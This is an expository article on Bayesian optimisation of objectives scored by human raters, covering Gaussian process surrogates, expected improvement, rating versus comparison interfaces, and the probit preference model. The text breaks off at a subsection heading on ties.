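# Bayesian optimisation of objectives measured only by human ratings or black-box evaluation

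## Background: finding the best configuration when each trial is costly

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money and no known formula links the settings to the result. A statistical model, fitted to the trials made so far, predicts how untried settings would do and how uncertain each prediction is. A rule then uses those predictions to choose the next trial. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the method to papers by Harold Kushner in 1964 and Jonas Močkus in the 1970s. Engineers used it for decades to design physical systems, and many machine-learning researchers adopted it after 2012, when Jasper Snoek and colleagues showed that it was useful for training deep neural networks.

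Suppose someone wants an image classifier that tells breeds of dog and cat apart accurately and gives explanations that people find good. Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta (2023) set up this task with ten breeds in *Interactive Personalization of Classifiers for Explainability using Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*. They used SHAP, a widely used explanation technique that shades the parts of a picture that mattered most to the prediction. They let three numbers vary. The dropout rate, which is the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, ranged from 0.01 to 0.6. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights, ranged from 0.00005 to 0.02. Sigma, which controls how much the software blurs a picture before dividing it into the segments that SHAP shades, ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. A configuration is one choice of all three numbers.

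To measure a configuration's accuracy, the researchers had to retrain the classifier, which took about ten minutes, and count its correct answers on images kept out of training. They also needed a person to rate its explanations. The rater looked at 12 explained pictures and gave each one three marks from 1 to 10, for how much of the animal's body the shading covered, how much of its main features it covered, and how well it kept off the background. The explanation rating was the average of these marks. Each participant rated 20 configurations in each of two tuning runs, rating for one run while the other was training. This came to 1,440 marks per participant and took 6.5 hours on average.

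The same problem arises in medicine. In *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024), a pathologist's assessment of a classifier's explanations guided its tuning, after tuning for accuracy alone had given disappointing results. Researchers in human-computer interaction call the general approach human-in-the-loop optimisation, and *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists exoskeletons, wearable interfaces, haptic displays and design tools among its uses.

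### Why the usual searches fit badly

The experimenter can measure accuracy and the explanation rating for a chosen configuration but has no formula or gradient for either, so both are black-box objectives. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) explain in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* that one can learn about such a function only by querying it at a point and getting back a possibly noisy response. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) give the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose settings Bayesian optimisation helped to tune. Observing whether AlphaGo won was enough, without a formula for its chance of winning under given settings.

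Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network's weights, requires knowing whether a small increase in each adjustable number would raise or lower the objective, and how steeply. These slopes can be calculated for the weights, but usually not for the dropout rate, because the accuracy is only known after a full training run. Franceschi and colleagues cover methods that recover such gradients under extra assumptions, but these methods can't differentiate a person's opinion. One could estimate the slopes by changing each setting slightly, retraining and asking the rater again. With three settings, that takes at least four trials per step, and a small change may well alter the explanations too little to show above the normal variation in the rater's marks.

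Grid search needs no gradient. It tries every combination from a fixed list of values for each setting, so the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of settings. Ten values for each of the three settings make 1,000 configurations, which would take about a week of uninterrupted training and 36,000 marks from one person. A fourth setting with ten values would multiply both by ten.

Franceschi and colleagues report a growing consensus that random search is the baseline to beat. If good configurations occupy half the range of each of three settings, and so an eighth of the whole space, 23 random draws give a 95% chance of hitting at least one. If they occupy only a quarter of each range, reaching the same chance takes 191 draws. Random search also doesn't use earlier ratings to choose the next configuration.

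Any method that must guard against the worst case needs this many trials. Brochu and colleagues cite a result for $d$ settings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and an objective that changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance. Guaranteeing an answer within $\epsilon$ of the best then takes $(C/2\epsilon)^d$ evaluations. With $C = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and three settings, that is 1,000 again. Bayesian optimisation gives up this guarantee. It assumes that the objective is reasonably smooth and aims to do well on average with few trials.

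### The loop

The procedure is short, and it is the same whether the score comes from a machine or a person.

1. **Initial trials.** The experimenter tries a handful of configurations spread over the allowed ranges, often at random, and records their scores.
2. **Model fit.** Software fits a surrogate model to all the scores so far. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried configuration a predicted mean and a standard deviation.
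3. **Choice.** An acquisition function scores untried configurations by how useful it would be to evaluate them, and the software looks for the highest. This costs no training and no ratings, so it can check thousands of candidates.
4. **New trial.** The experimenter retrains the classifier with the chosen configuration, and the rater marks its explanations.
5. **Update.** The new score joins the data, and the process returns to step 2 until the budget of trials runs out.

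At the end of the search, the experimenter can keep either the configuration with the best observed score or the one with the highest predicted mean. When scores are noisy, the predicted mean is the safer guide because the top score may be partly due to luck. With two objectives, there may be no single best configuration but a Pareto front, the set of configurations for which any alternative that does better on one objective does worse on the other.

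A Gaussian process treats the unknown objective as a random draw from a distribution over functions. Two ingredients define that distribution: a mean function, often just a constant, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which sets how closely the scores at configurations $x$ and $x'$ should move together. A common kernel is

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation before any data arrive and $\ell$ is a length scale. Neighbouring configurations get a correlation near 1 and distant ones a correlation near 0. Each setting can have its own length scale, and a long one means that the setting hardly matters. Software commonly picks these values by asking which would make the observed scores most probable.

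Now let $y$ be the list of observed scores, measured from the prior mean. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between every pair of tried configurations, let $k_x$ hold those between a new configuration $x$ and each tried one, and let $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ be the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction at $x$ is a normal distribution with

$$\mu(x) = k_x^{\top}\,(K + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1}\, y$$

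$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x, x) - k_x^{\top}\,(K + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1}\, k_x$$

The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the earlier scores, in which nearby trials tend to count most and near-duplicates split their weight. The variance is the prior variance minus the part that the earlier trials account for. For example, suppose one earlier trial scored one unit above the prior mean, the prior standard deviation is 1, and a new configuration has a correlation of 0.8 with that trial. Without noise, the new configuration's predicted score is 0.8 above the prior mean, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the earlier score had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the prediction falls to 0.64 and its standard deviation rises to about 0.70.

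The second formula does not include the scores $y$. As long as the kernel and noise level stay fixed, the model's uncertainty depends only on where the trials were, so it is the same whether a rater's scores are consistent or contradictory. Correcting this requires re-estimating the noise level.

Gaussian processes have practical limits too. The computation grows with the cube of the number of trials, which is no problem at 20 trials but slow at several thousand. According to Frazier, most successful applications have 20 settings or fewer. A sensible kernel is hard to design when some settings are categories or exist only when another setting takes a certain value.

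### Choosing the next trial

Always trying the configuration with the highest predicted mean tends to trap the search near an early success. Always trying the most uncertain one spends trials on regions that are probably bad. The upper confidence bound adds the two considerations together:

$$\text{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

The experimenter chooses the exploration weight $\kappa$. Some schedules for setting it have theoretical backing, and they explore a lot. One that Brochu and colleagues reproduce ensures, with high probability, that the average shortfall per trial shrinks towards zero in the long run. For three settings and a 10% allowed chance that this guarantee fails, $\kappa$ starts near 2.6 and reaches about 5.3 by the twentieth trial.

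Expected improvement has no such weight to choose. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. One trial remains, and afterwards the experimenter must keep the best configuration evaluated. If the best score so far is $f^*$, trying $x$ gains $f(x) - f^*$ when that is positive and nothing otherwise. Averaging the gain over the predicted distribution gives

$$\text{EI}(x) = (\mu(x) - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x) - f^*}{\sigma(x)}$$

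where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\varphi$ its density. With noisy scores, Brochu and colleagues replace the best observed score by the highest predicted mean among the configurations already tried.

Consider a choice between two untried configurations when the best accuracy so far is 0.90.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.04 |
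| Upper confidence bound, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Expected improvement | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Probability of beating 0.90 | 50% | 31% |

For A, $z$ is 0 and the expected improvement is 0.01 × 0.399. For B, $z$ is −0.5 and the expected improvement is −0.02 × 0.309 + 0.04 × 0.352. Both rules pick B. It will probably turn out worse than what the experimenter already has, but if it is better, the improvement will be larger on average than A's. Kushner's original rule, which used only the probability of improvement, would have picked A. The confidence bound would also pick A if $\kappa$ were below two thirds, so the choice depends partly on how much exploration the experimenter has asked for.

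Expected improvement is optimal only when the next trial is the last. Planning several trials ahead is possible in principle, but Frazier judges that the drawbacks of the approximations it requires often outweigh the benefit.

### Opaque evaluators and human raters

Bayesian optimisation works without anyone understanding how a score is produced, so it is natural to treat a human rater as another black box, and this works up to a point. But the term "black box" is used for two quite different things.

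An opaque evaluator is a hidden procedure that returns a repeatable number, such as a simulator or a service that scores a classifier on a secret test set. If the experimenter submits the same trained classifier twice, it gets the same accuracy. Retraining from a different random start changes the accuracy a little, so the objective is still somewhat noisy, but the experimenter can measure that noise by retraining overnight.

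A human rater may give the same explanation a 6 before lunch and a 7 after it. Asking again is slow, and Frazier notes that people will tolerate only a limited number of questions. The second rating may also depend on the first, since the rater may remember it. Brochu and colleagues add that numerical scales differ from person to person, that one person's scale drifts over time, and that early examples anchor later ratings. The rater can also change their mind about what a good explanation is.

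Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that people may change their objective during the search, while the usual preference models assume one fixed function. A standard Gaussian process does not account for when a score was given, so it blends the scores a rater gave under an old standard with those given under a new one, and the predicted optimum may suit neither.

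The standard assumptions about noise also fit human ratings poorly. According to Frazier, almost all work on Bayesian optimisation assumes that noise is independent between evaluations and Gaussian with constant variance. Drift and anchoring make a rater's errors correlated. On a scale that stops at 10, ratings near the top have little room to err upwards, so they probably vary less than ratings in the middle. Franceschi and colleagues describe one remedy for noise that varies with the configuration, a second Gaussian process that predicts the noise, but this would be hard to learn from 20 ratings.

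Even well-behaved noise is most harmful when the search is comparing good configurations of similar quality, because that is where it most needs precision. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulates human feedback in which noise reverses the order of two options more often when the true gap between them is smaller. If a rater's scores vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the rater will put two explanations whose true scores differ by half a point in the wrong order about 36% of the time. If the true scores differ by three points, the error rate falls to about 2%.

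Expected improvement also depends on the units of the score. B beat A because a large possible gain outweighed a small likely one. That comparison makes sense for accuracy, where each percentage point is the same number of extra correct answers, but rating points may not all be worth the same to the rater. Suppose the best explanations so far average 6, configuration C is sure to get 7, and D has even odds of 9 or 5. In rating points, D has the larger expected improvement, 1.5 against 1. But if going from 7 to 9 is worth only half as much to the rater as going from 6 to 7, D's expected gain drops to 0.75 and C is the better trial.

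## Ratings, comparisons and rankings as measurements

The optimiser receives only the answers that the interface lets a rater give. Most methods assume that the rater assigns each option a hidden value, called the latent score, and that every answer reflects these scores with some error. Answer formats differ in how much information they give about the scores.

Suppose a rater judges four explanations, A to D. If the rater gives A a 7, the optimiser can compare it with the 5 that the rater gave B an hour ago, because both marks are on the rater's own scale. A choice of A over B gives only their order, and adding three points to every latent score would not change any choice. A ranking of all four gives the order of all six pairs. In a ranking with distances, the rater also places the explanations on labelled levels, perhaps from "terrible" to "excellent", which can show that A is far ahead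 of B while B and C are close. A tie means that two explanations are about equally good. "I don't know" leaves their order open, for instance because the rater can't make sense of either one.

The number of possible answers limits the information in each one. One bit is what the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides.

| Answer format | Possible answers | Information at most |
|---|---|---|
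| Choice between two | 2 | 1.0 bit |
| Choice between two, ties allowed | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Strict ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Ranking of four, ties allowed | 75 | 6.2 bits |
| Ranking of four on ten labelled levels | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |

Real answers carry less information because raters make errors. If a rater picks the better of two options 75% of the time, each choice gives about 0.19 bits. A ranking with distances (the last row) has as many possible answers as four separate ratings, so formally it is four ratings made at the same time. In practice it may produce different answers, because the rater positions the items relative to one another.

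### The case for comparisons

Brochu and colleagues favour comparisons because ratings differ between people, drift over time and are subject to anchoring. If a rater becomes one point stricter after lunch, an explanation worth 6 gets a 6 in the morning and one worth 6.5 gets a 5.5 in the afternoon, so the ratings put them in the wrong order. If the rater had seen both in the afternoon, the stricter standard would have applied to both, and the rater would have preferred the better one.

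This protection has limits. Differences between people's scales don't matter when one person does all the rating. Comparisons also can't correct for a change in what the rater wants. A rater who used to care about how much of the animal the shading covers, but now cares about a clean background, will reverse some earlier choices.

Brochu and colleagues' experiment doesn't test their claim either, because it had no rating condition. Five people looked for a target image among 38 rendered materials by repeatedly choosing between two images. They needed 8.6 rounds on average when the new image was selected by expected improvement and 18.4 when it was selected at random, so choices are evidently enough to guide a search.

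Research on order effects supports the worry about ratings. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* describes two opposing effects, in which people shift a judgement towards their previous response and away from the previous item. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* cites an analysis of the "Idol" television contests, in which singers who followed a weak contestant tended to get worse evaluations. Such carry-over could mislead an optimiser, because it often follows a good configuration with a similar one. If the first high rating raises the second, the pair can look like evidence that the whole region is good.

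*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments that tested ratings against paired comparisons. Each experiment used 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some people gave a number for every item, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number.

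| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photos | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
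| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster than rating and had less error in every task. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a fuller version of this work, points out that ratings can be assumed to contain everything comparisons do, because they can be sorted into an order, only if both formats have the same kind of error. People apparently don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

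The result is weaker for matters of opinion. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so "error" means disagreement between people, and the gaps are only 2 and 5 percentage points. In the tasks with correct answers, the researchers counted two equal ratings as half an error, which penalises people who rate in round numbers. Some of the time saved may come from the pairing, since comparing 16 items two at a time takes half as many answers as rating each one.

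Comparisons can have less error per answer and still be worse than ratings, because each one carries less information. Shah and colleagues also worked out how accurately the best possible method could recover $d$ latent scores from $n$ answers. For ratings whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error per item is $d\sigma^2/n$. With 20 items, 200 ratings and a standard deviation of one point, that is 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 points. The error from comparisons shrinks at the same rate as $n$ grows, but it includes an extra factor that can become large when the items' scores are far apart. Comparisons are therefore better only if their noise is low enough. Shah and colleagues advise first measuring the noise of both formats on a few items with known answers. Matters of taste have no known answers, but the experimenter can ask the same questions twice and count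 the reversals.

Context can affect comparisons too. The International Telecommunication Union's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) describes a test by laboratories in four countries of whether a picture's score changed when the other pictures in the session were mostly good or mostly bad. The score changed with a comparison method, and changed more with a method in which viewers rated how damaged a picture looked. The laboratories found no such effect when viewers rated both a reference picture and a test picture and the analysis used the difference. This is some evidence for keeping ratings but always collecting them alongside a fixed reference.

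### What a choice leaves out

A rater who finds A slightly better than B gives the same answer as one who finds it far better. Timing the answer might recover some of the difference at no cost to the rater, because people tend to choose quickly when they have a clear preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option. If $r$ is the gap between the latent scores of A and B, and the thresholds are at 1 and −1, then

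$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2r}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{\tanh(r)}{r}$$

With a gap of 2, the rater chooses A 98.2% of the time and takes 0.48 time units on average. With a gap of 4, the figures are 99.97% and 0.25. Telling these two cases apart from choices alone would take hundreds of choices, but the average decision time differs by almost half. According to the variance formulas of Sawarni and colleagues, timing makes a pair with a gap of 2 nearly seven times as informative, but the gain is less than 20% for a gap of 0.5. Timing helps least when the options are close, which happens more often as a search approaches good configurations.

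Shvartsman, Letham and colleagues (2024) added response times to Gaussian process models and got better estimates of latent values on three real datasets (*Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences*). The approach requires an estimate of how long people spend taking in the options before they start to decide. Researchers often treat this time as constant for pictures, but it may vary with the content of a text. If a rater is interrupted, the longer response time will also make the model overestimate how hard the decision was.

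Choices from different rounds also have to be linked. If a rater compares A with B and then C with D, the answers don't show whether A is better than C. The surrogate model helps a little, because it assumes that similar configurations have similar scores. Many optimisers also link rounds by keeping the best item so far on the screen. McCourt and Dewancker (2019), in *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork*, did this with people choosing colours for abstract art, and some of them asked why the winner never went away. One person admitted to picking images that might steer the system towards better ones later, instead of the image they preferred, and a preference model would wrongly treat those choices as preferences.

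Ties are common enough that raters should be able to report them. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most were approximately consistent and revealed at least one genuine indifference, typically more than three. When people are forced to choose between items they are indifferent to, their choice is nearly random. McCourt and Dewancker model a tie as a third possible answer, which indicates that two latent scores are close. They simulated a rater who declares a tie whenever two values differ by less than some tolerance. The search stalled when the tolerance was large and kept improving when it was small, though the smallest tolerance was not consistently the best.

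#### Circular and missing preferences

A careful rater can prefer explanation A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen, for example, when the rater cares about three qualities and picks whichever explanation is better on more of them.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the body | A | B | C |
| Covers the main features | B | C | A |
| Keeps off the background | C | A | B |

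A beats B on body and background, B beats C on body and features, and C beats A on features and background. No set of latent scores can reproduce these circular preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the same point about the models AI developers use to learn from human feedback, most of which give each response a single score. An optimiser built on latent scores has to treat at least one of the three choices as an error.

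Suppose now that the rows represent three raters who vote. Each rater is perfectly consistent, but the majority preference forms the same cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the scores fitted to such a group depend on which comparisons are in the data. A Bayesian optimiser selects the comparisons, so its early selections could determine which explanation ranks first.

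People sometimes have no settled preference. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment with two options that differed in pollution and in one other respect. Of 104 people asked to choose, 48% took the less polluting option. Another 170 people adjusted one option until they considered the two equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied the same preference. If people had fixed preferences, the two tasks should have given similar results. One way to detect a missing preference is to see whether someone would pay a small price to postpone the decision.

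*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that circular and missing preferences appear together in its experimental data. Its authors know of no empirically tested model in the standard form for choice under uncertainty that allows both. For now, a designer can at least record "I don't know" separately from a tie and repeat some comparisons to see whether an apparent circle persists.

### Six interfaces compared

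Ou and colleagues compared six answer formats in a study written in 2022 and published in 2026. They recruited 635 people online and kept 360 after quality checks, with 30 for each combination of format and task. Half of the participants tuned four settings of a program that summarises news articles, and the others tuned five colour settings for photos. Each person worked through three articles or photos.

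The six formats were a single rating, a choice between two, several ratings side by side, a strict ranking, a ranking with ties, and a ranking with distances. The choice between two and the ranking with distances also allowed ties, and every format included an "I don't know" option. In the first four rounds, participants judged outputs from settings spread over the allowed range. From the fifth round on, a Bayesian optimiser chose the settings, and participants could stop whenever they were satisfied. Every run ended within 20 rounds.

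People took more rounds when rating single outputs than when choosing between two, both for text (p = .007) and for photos (p = .023). The round counts are fairly comparable because the optimiser always kept the current best in the pair, so each round added only one new output. But the effect was small, and people may stop because they are tired as well as because they are satisfied.

In the text task, people used "I don't know" about seven times as often with strict ranking as they did when ranking with distances. Many of these answers were probably ties that strict ranking didn't allow.

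Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances. They write that it produced significantly higher scores than all the other formats in both tasks, but their published statistics support this only for photos. The table below compares the other formats to ranking with distances. "Direct mark" is the value participants gave, and "learned score" is the latent score the optimiser inferred from their choices or rankings.

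| Format | Measure | Text summaries | Photo colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Direct mark | Lower (p = .012) | Lower (p < .001) |
| Several ratings | Direct mark | No clear difference (p = .169) | Lower (p < .001) |
| Choice between two | Learned score | Higher (p < .001) | Lower (p < .001) |
| Strict ranking | Learned score | No clear difference (p = .780) | Lower (p = .032) |
| Ranking with ties | Learned score | No clear difference (p = .390) | Lower (p = .028) |

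For text, ranking with distances clearly beat only the single rating, and it lost to the choice between two. For photos, its lead over the other two rankings is fragile. A Bonferroni correction for the three learned-score comparisons would divide the usual .05 threshold by three, requiring p below .017.

It is also doubtful whether the learned scores are comparable. The researchers used one optimiser for ratings, another for choices between two, and their own extension of the latter for rankings. Each beat random search in simulations, but that doesn't show they are equally good. Latent scores also have no natural unit. A model with few comparisons keeps its estimates close to the average, and more comparisons let them spread out. A format that yields more comparisons per round can therefore produce a higher top score even if its users are no happier. The direct marks have a similar problem,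 since some came from sliders and others from labelled boxes.

The three ranking formats shared an optimiser, so comparing them is the fairest test of whether distances help. However, Ou and colleagues fitted that optimiser to the order of the items, so the distances seem not to have influenced the search. They also discarded ties, which people in the text task expressed about twice as often when ranking with distances as when ranking with ties. If the advantage for photos is real, it probably came from people answering more carefully or consistently, and an optimiser that used the distances and ties might do even better.

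Satisfaction differed little between the formats. For text, ranking with distances scored about 9 points out of 100 higher than several ratings side by side (p = .024), but did not differ significantly from the choice between two or the other rankings. For photos, it did not differ significantly from any of these four formats, though people felt they had given clearer feedback with ranking with distances than with a choice between two, by about 14 points (p < .001).

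On this evidence, ranking with distances is worth trying for pictures that people can take in at a glance. For texts, which take longer to read, asking people to choose between two looks at least as good.

### Designing the questions

Written anchors give a scale a fixed meaning. On a ten-point scale for how much of the animal the shading covers, 1 could be "none of the body", 5 "about half" and 10 "all of it". Distinct descriptions are easier to write for five points than for ten, and using five loses only a modest amount of precision. If a rater's own error has a standard deviation of one point on the ten-point scale, rounding to whole marks raises it to about 1.04 and rounding to five levels to about 1.19. Anchors don't make judges agree, though. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* notes that judges' scores can still differ significantly despite guidelines and extensive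 training.

Raters also need to know what range to expect. Participants in McCourt and Dewancker's study asked which colours were available, and the researchers concluded that people could hardly judge with confidence without knowing this. ITU recommends showing examples of the extremes. It also recommends sessions of no more than half an hour, with about five practice items at the start of the first session and three at the start of later ones. The experimenter discards the practice scores. For a classifier, the practice items can be pictures explained by networks that the experimenter has already trained, so they take a few minutes of the rater's time and require no extra network training.

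ITU also advises presenting items in random order, so that the effects of tiredness and adaptation balance out. Bayesian optimisation can't do this, because each configuration depends on the earlier answers, and later configurations tend to be better. The experimenter can instead show the same reference explanation every few rounds. If its mark falls from 6 to 5, the rater has probably become stricter, and the experimenter can correct the other marks to match.

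Splitting a judgement into sub-ratings, as Chandramouli and colleagues did with their three marks per picture, shows what the rater liked or disliked. Averaging the marks can also reduce noise. If each mark has an error of one point and the errors are independent, the average of three has an error of 0.58. But a rater who likes a picture overall may raise all three marks together, and with a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, the average still has an error of 0.86. Averaging fixes how much each quality counts, so it always gives a consistent order and the circle in the table above can't arise. These fixed weights may not match the rater's priorities, but asking for an overall mark occasionally would show whether they do.

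Ou and colleagues suggest showing lists of items when the experimenter can only ask a few times, and pairs when quick decisions matter most. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts rated pairwise comparison as easier to use than group comparison, though the sample was too small for statistical significance. Software for longer lists exists. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues, 2020) handles comparisons and rankings within groups of any size, and *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (Nguyen, Tay and colleagues, 2020) also accepts ties.

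When each new configuration takes ten minutes to train, the experimenter can show the latest explanations beside stored ones from two or three earlier configurations. This gives the rater something to compare them with and links the rounds together. The rater's attention then becomes the limit, because a list of four configurations with 12 pictures each puts 48 pictures on the screen. It may be better to show the same two or three animals for every configuration in a round and change the animals between rounds.

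## Learning a hidden score from comparisons and choosing the next question

A Gaussian process can treat a rater's marks as noisy measurements of the objective. A choice between two explanations is not a number, so the model also needs a formula for the probability of each choice given the latent scores. Software can then infer the scores from the choices. Most preferential Bayesian optimisation (Bayesian optimisation from comparisons alone) uses a formula derived in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) or a close variant of it.

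### The probit model

Let $f(x)$ be the latent score of configuration $x$. Suppose the rater perceives each score with a separate error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and picks whichever option seems better. The rater then prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ when

$$f(x_1) + \varepsilon_1 > f(x_2) + \varepsilon_2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < f(x_1) - f(x_2)$$

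The difference between two independent errors is also normal, with variance $2\sigma^2$. Dividing both sides by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ therefore gives

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(x_1) - f(x_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ as in the formula for expected improvement. Statisticians call this the probit model. If $\sigma = 1$ and the latent scores differ by 1, the rater picks the better option with probability $\Phi(0.71)$, or 76%. A gap of 2 raises this to 92%, and with no gap the choice is a coin toss. Some later papers replace $\Phi$ with the logistic curve from the response-time model above, which has nearly the same shape.

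Like the usual noise model for ratings, this model assumes that errors are independent and equal in size. That assumption fails when a rater finds cluttered pictures harder to judge than clean ones.

### What comparisons can identify

The formula depends only on the gap between two scores divided by the rater's error, $\sigma$, so adding a constant to every score, or multiplying all the scores and $\sigma$ by the same number, doesn't change the result.

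| $f(x_1)$ | $f(x_2)$ | $\sigma$ | Chance of choosing $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 102 | 101 | 1 | 76% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 76% |

These three cases cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons, so comparisons fix neither a zero nor a unit. We can only estimate a gap as a multiple of the rater's error, using how inconsistent their choices are. If someone picks A over B in 76% of many repeated trials, the gap is one $\sigma$, but if they pick A every time, the gap could be $4\sigma$ or $40\sigma$.

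Software sets the score's zero and unit by convention. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) fix both $\sigma$ and the prior standard deviation of the scores. When they varied $\sigma$ from a quarter to four times its default on seven simulated problems, the search did about equally well at every value. The convention is harmless for finding one person's favourite, because the same configuration is best under any zero or unit. It matters when someone adds the score to an accuracy or averages it with another rater's score.

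Comparisons leave the scores even more uncertain when they don't connect, because adding a different constant to the scores in each separate group doesn't change the probability of any answer. *Adaptive KappaSharp* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons linking $N$ options into $G$ connected groups give information about only $N - G$ differences. Twenty comparisons between 40 different configurations form 20 groups and inform 20 differences, which leaves half of the unknowns to the prior. Twenty comparisons in a chain, each sharing a configuration with the last, involve 21 configurations and leave only one constant free. Only the surrogate model's smoothness assumption links separate groups, and the rater's answers can't directly correct that assumption.

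### Fitting the scores

With ratings, a normal prior and normal noise produce a normal posterior, so the prediction formulas given earlier are exact. A comparison instead multiplies the prior by the S-shaped curve $\Phi$, which leaves almost no weight on functions that contradict the answer and barely changes the weight on those that agree with it. The resulting posterior is lopsided, and its mean and variance have no simple formula.

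Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which puts a normal distribution in its place. The first step finds the most probable scores by minimising

$$S(f) = -\sum_{k} \ln \Phi(z_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f^{\top} K^{-1} f$$

where $z_k$ is the winner's lead in comparison $k$ divided by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and $K$ holds the kernel values. The first term penalises scores that make the rater's answers improbable, and the second penalises scores that the prior considers improbable. This function is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum. The second step centres a normal distribution on the solution and gives it the same curvature as the true posterior has there.

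The model can then predict choices the rater has never made. If $v$ is the variance of the predicted gap between two options, the chance that the first wins is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + v}}\right)$$

With a gap of 1 and $\sigma = 1$, the predicted chance that the higher-scoring option is preferred is 76% if the gap is known exactly, but 69% if its variance is $v = 2$. Computing time now grows with the cube of the number of different options rather than the number of comparisons, so asking again about old options adds little computing time.

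Unlike in the ratings model, the uncertainty depends on the rater's answer. An expected answer reduces it only slightly. By the curvature formula, a win for an option with a 98% chance of winning under the fitted scores adds about a sixth as much precision as the outcome of an even contest.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the rater. If two options have independent priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the exact mean and standard deviation of the gap between them are easy to calculate after one answer in favour of the first.

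| Rater's error $\sigma$ | Exact gap | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 ± 1.17 | 0.72 ± 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 ± 0.86 | 0.34 ± 0.55 |

The approximation is close for an error-prone rater, but for a careful one the true posterior is almost a bell curve with its left half cut off. Its peak is right beside the cut, so an approximation centred on the peak understates both the gap and the uncertainty.

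Alessio Benavoli and colleagues derived the exact posterior for the probit model. It is a skew Gaussian process, which generalises the Gaussian process to allow lopsided distributions. Using it usually requires drawing many random samples, which Shao and colleagues note takes substantially more computation than the Laplace approximation. Shao and colleagues also tested two methods that avoid the Laplace approximation, and both found worse solutions than the Laplace version. But those two methods chose their questions by expected improvement, while the Laplace version used a newer rule, so the result doesn't show which approximation is better.

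Chu and Ghahramani use the standard method of choosing the length scales and $\sigma$ that make the data most probable, which is difficult with only 20 answers. Siivola and colleagues avoid this difficulty in simulations by fitting an ordinary Gaussian process to 2,500 noise-free scores, which an experimenter could not get from a real rater. Results obtained this way probably overstate how well the method would do with people.

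#### Ties and larger sets

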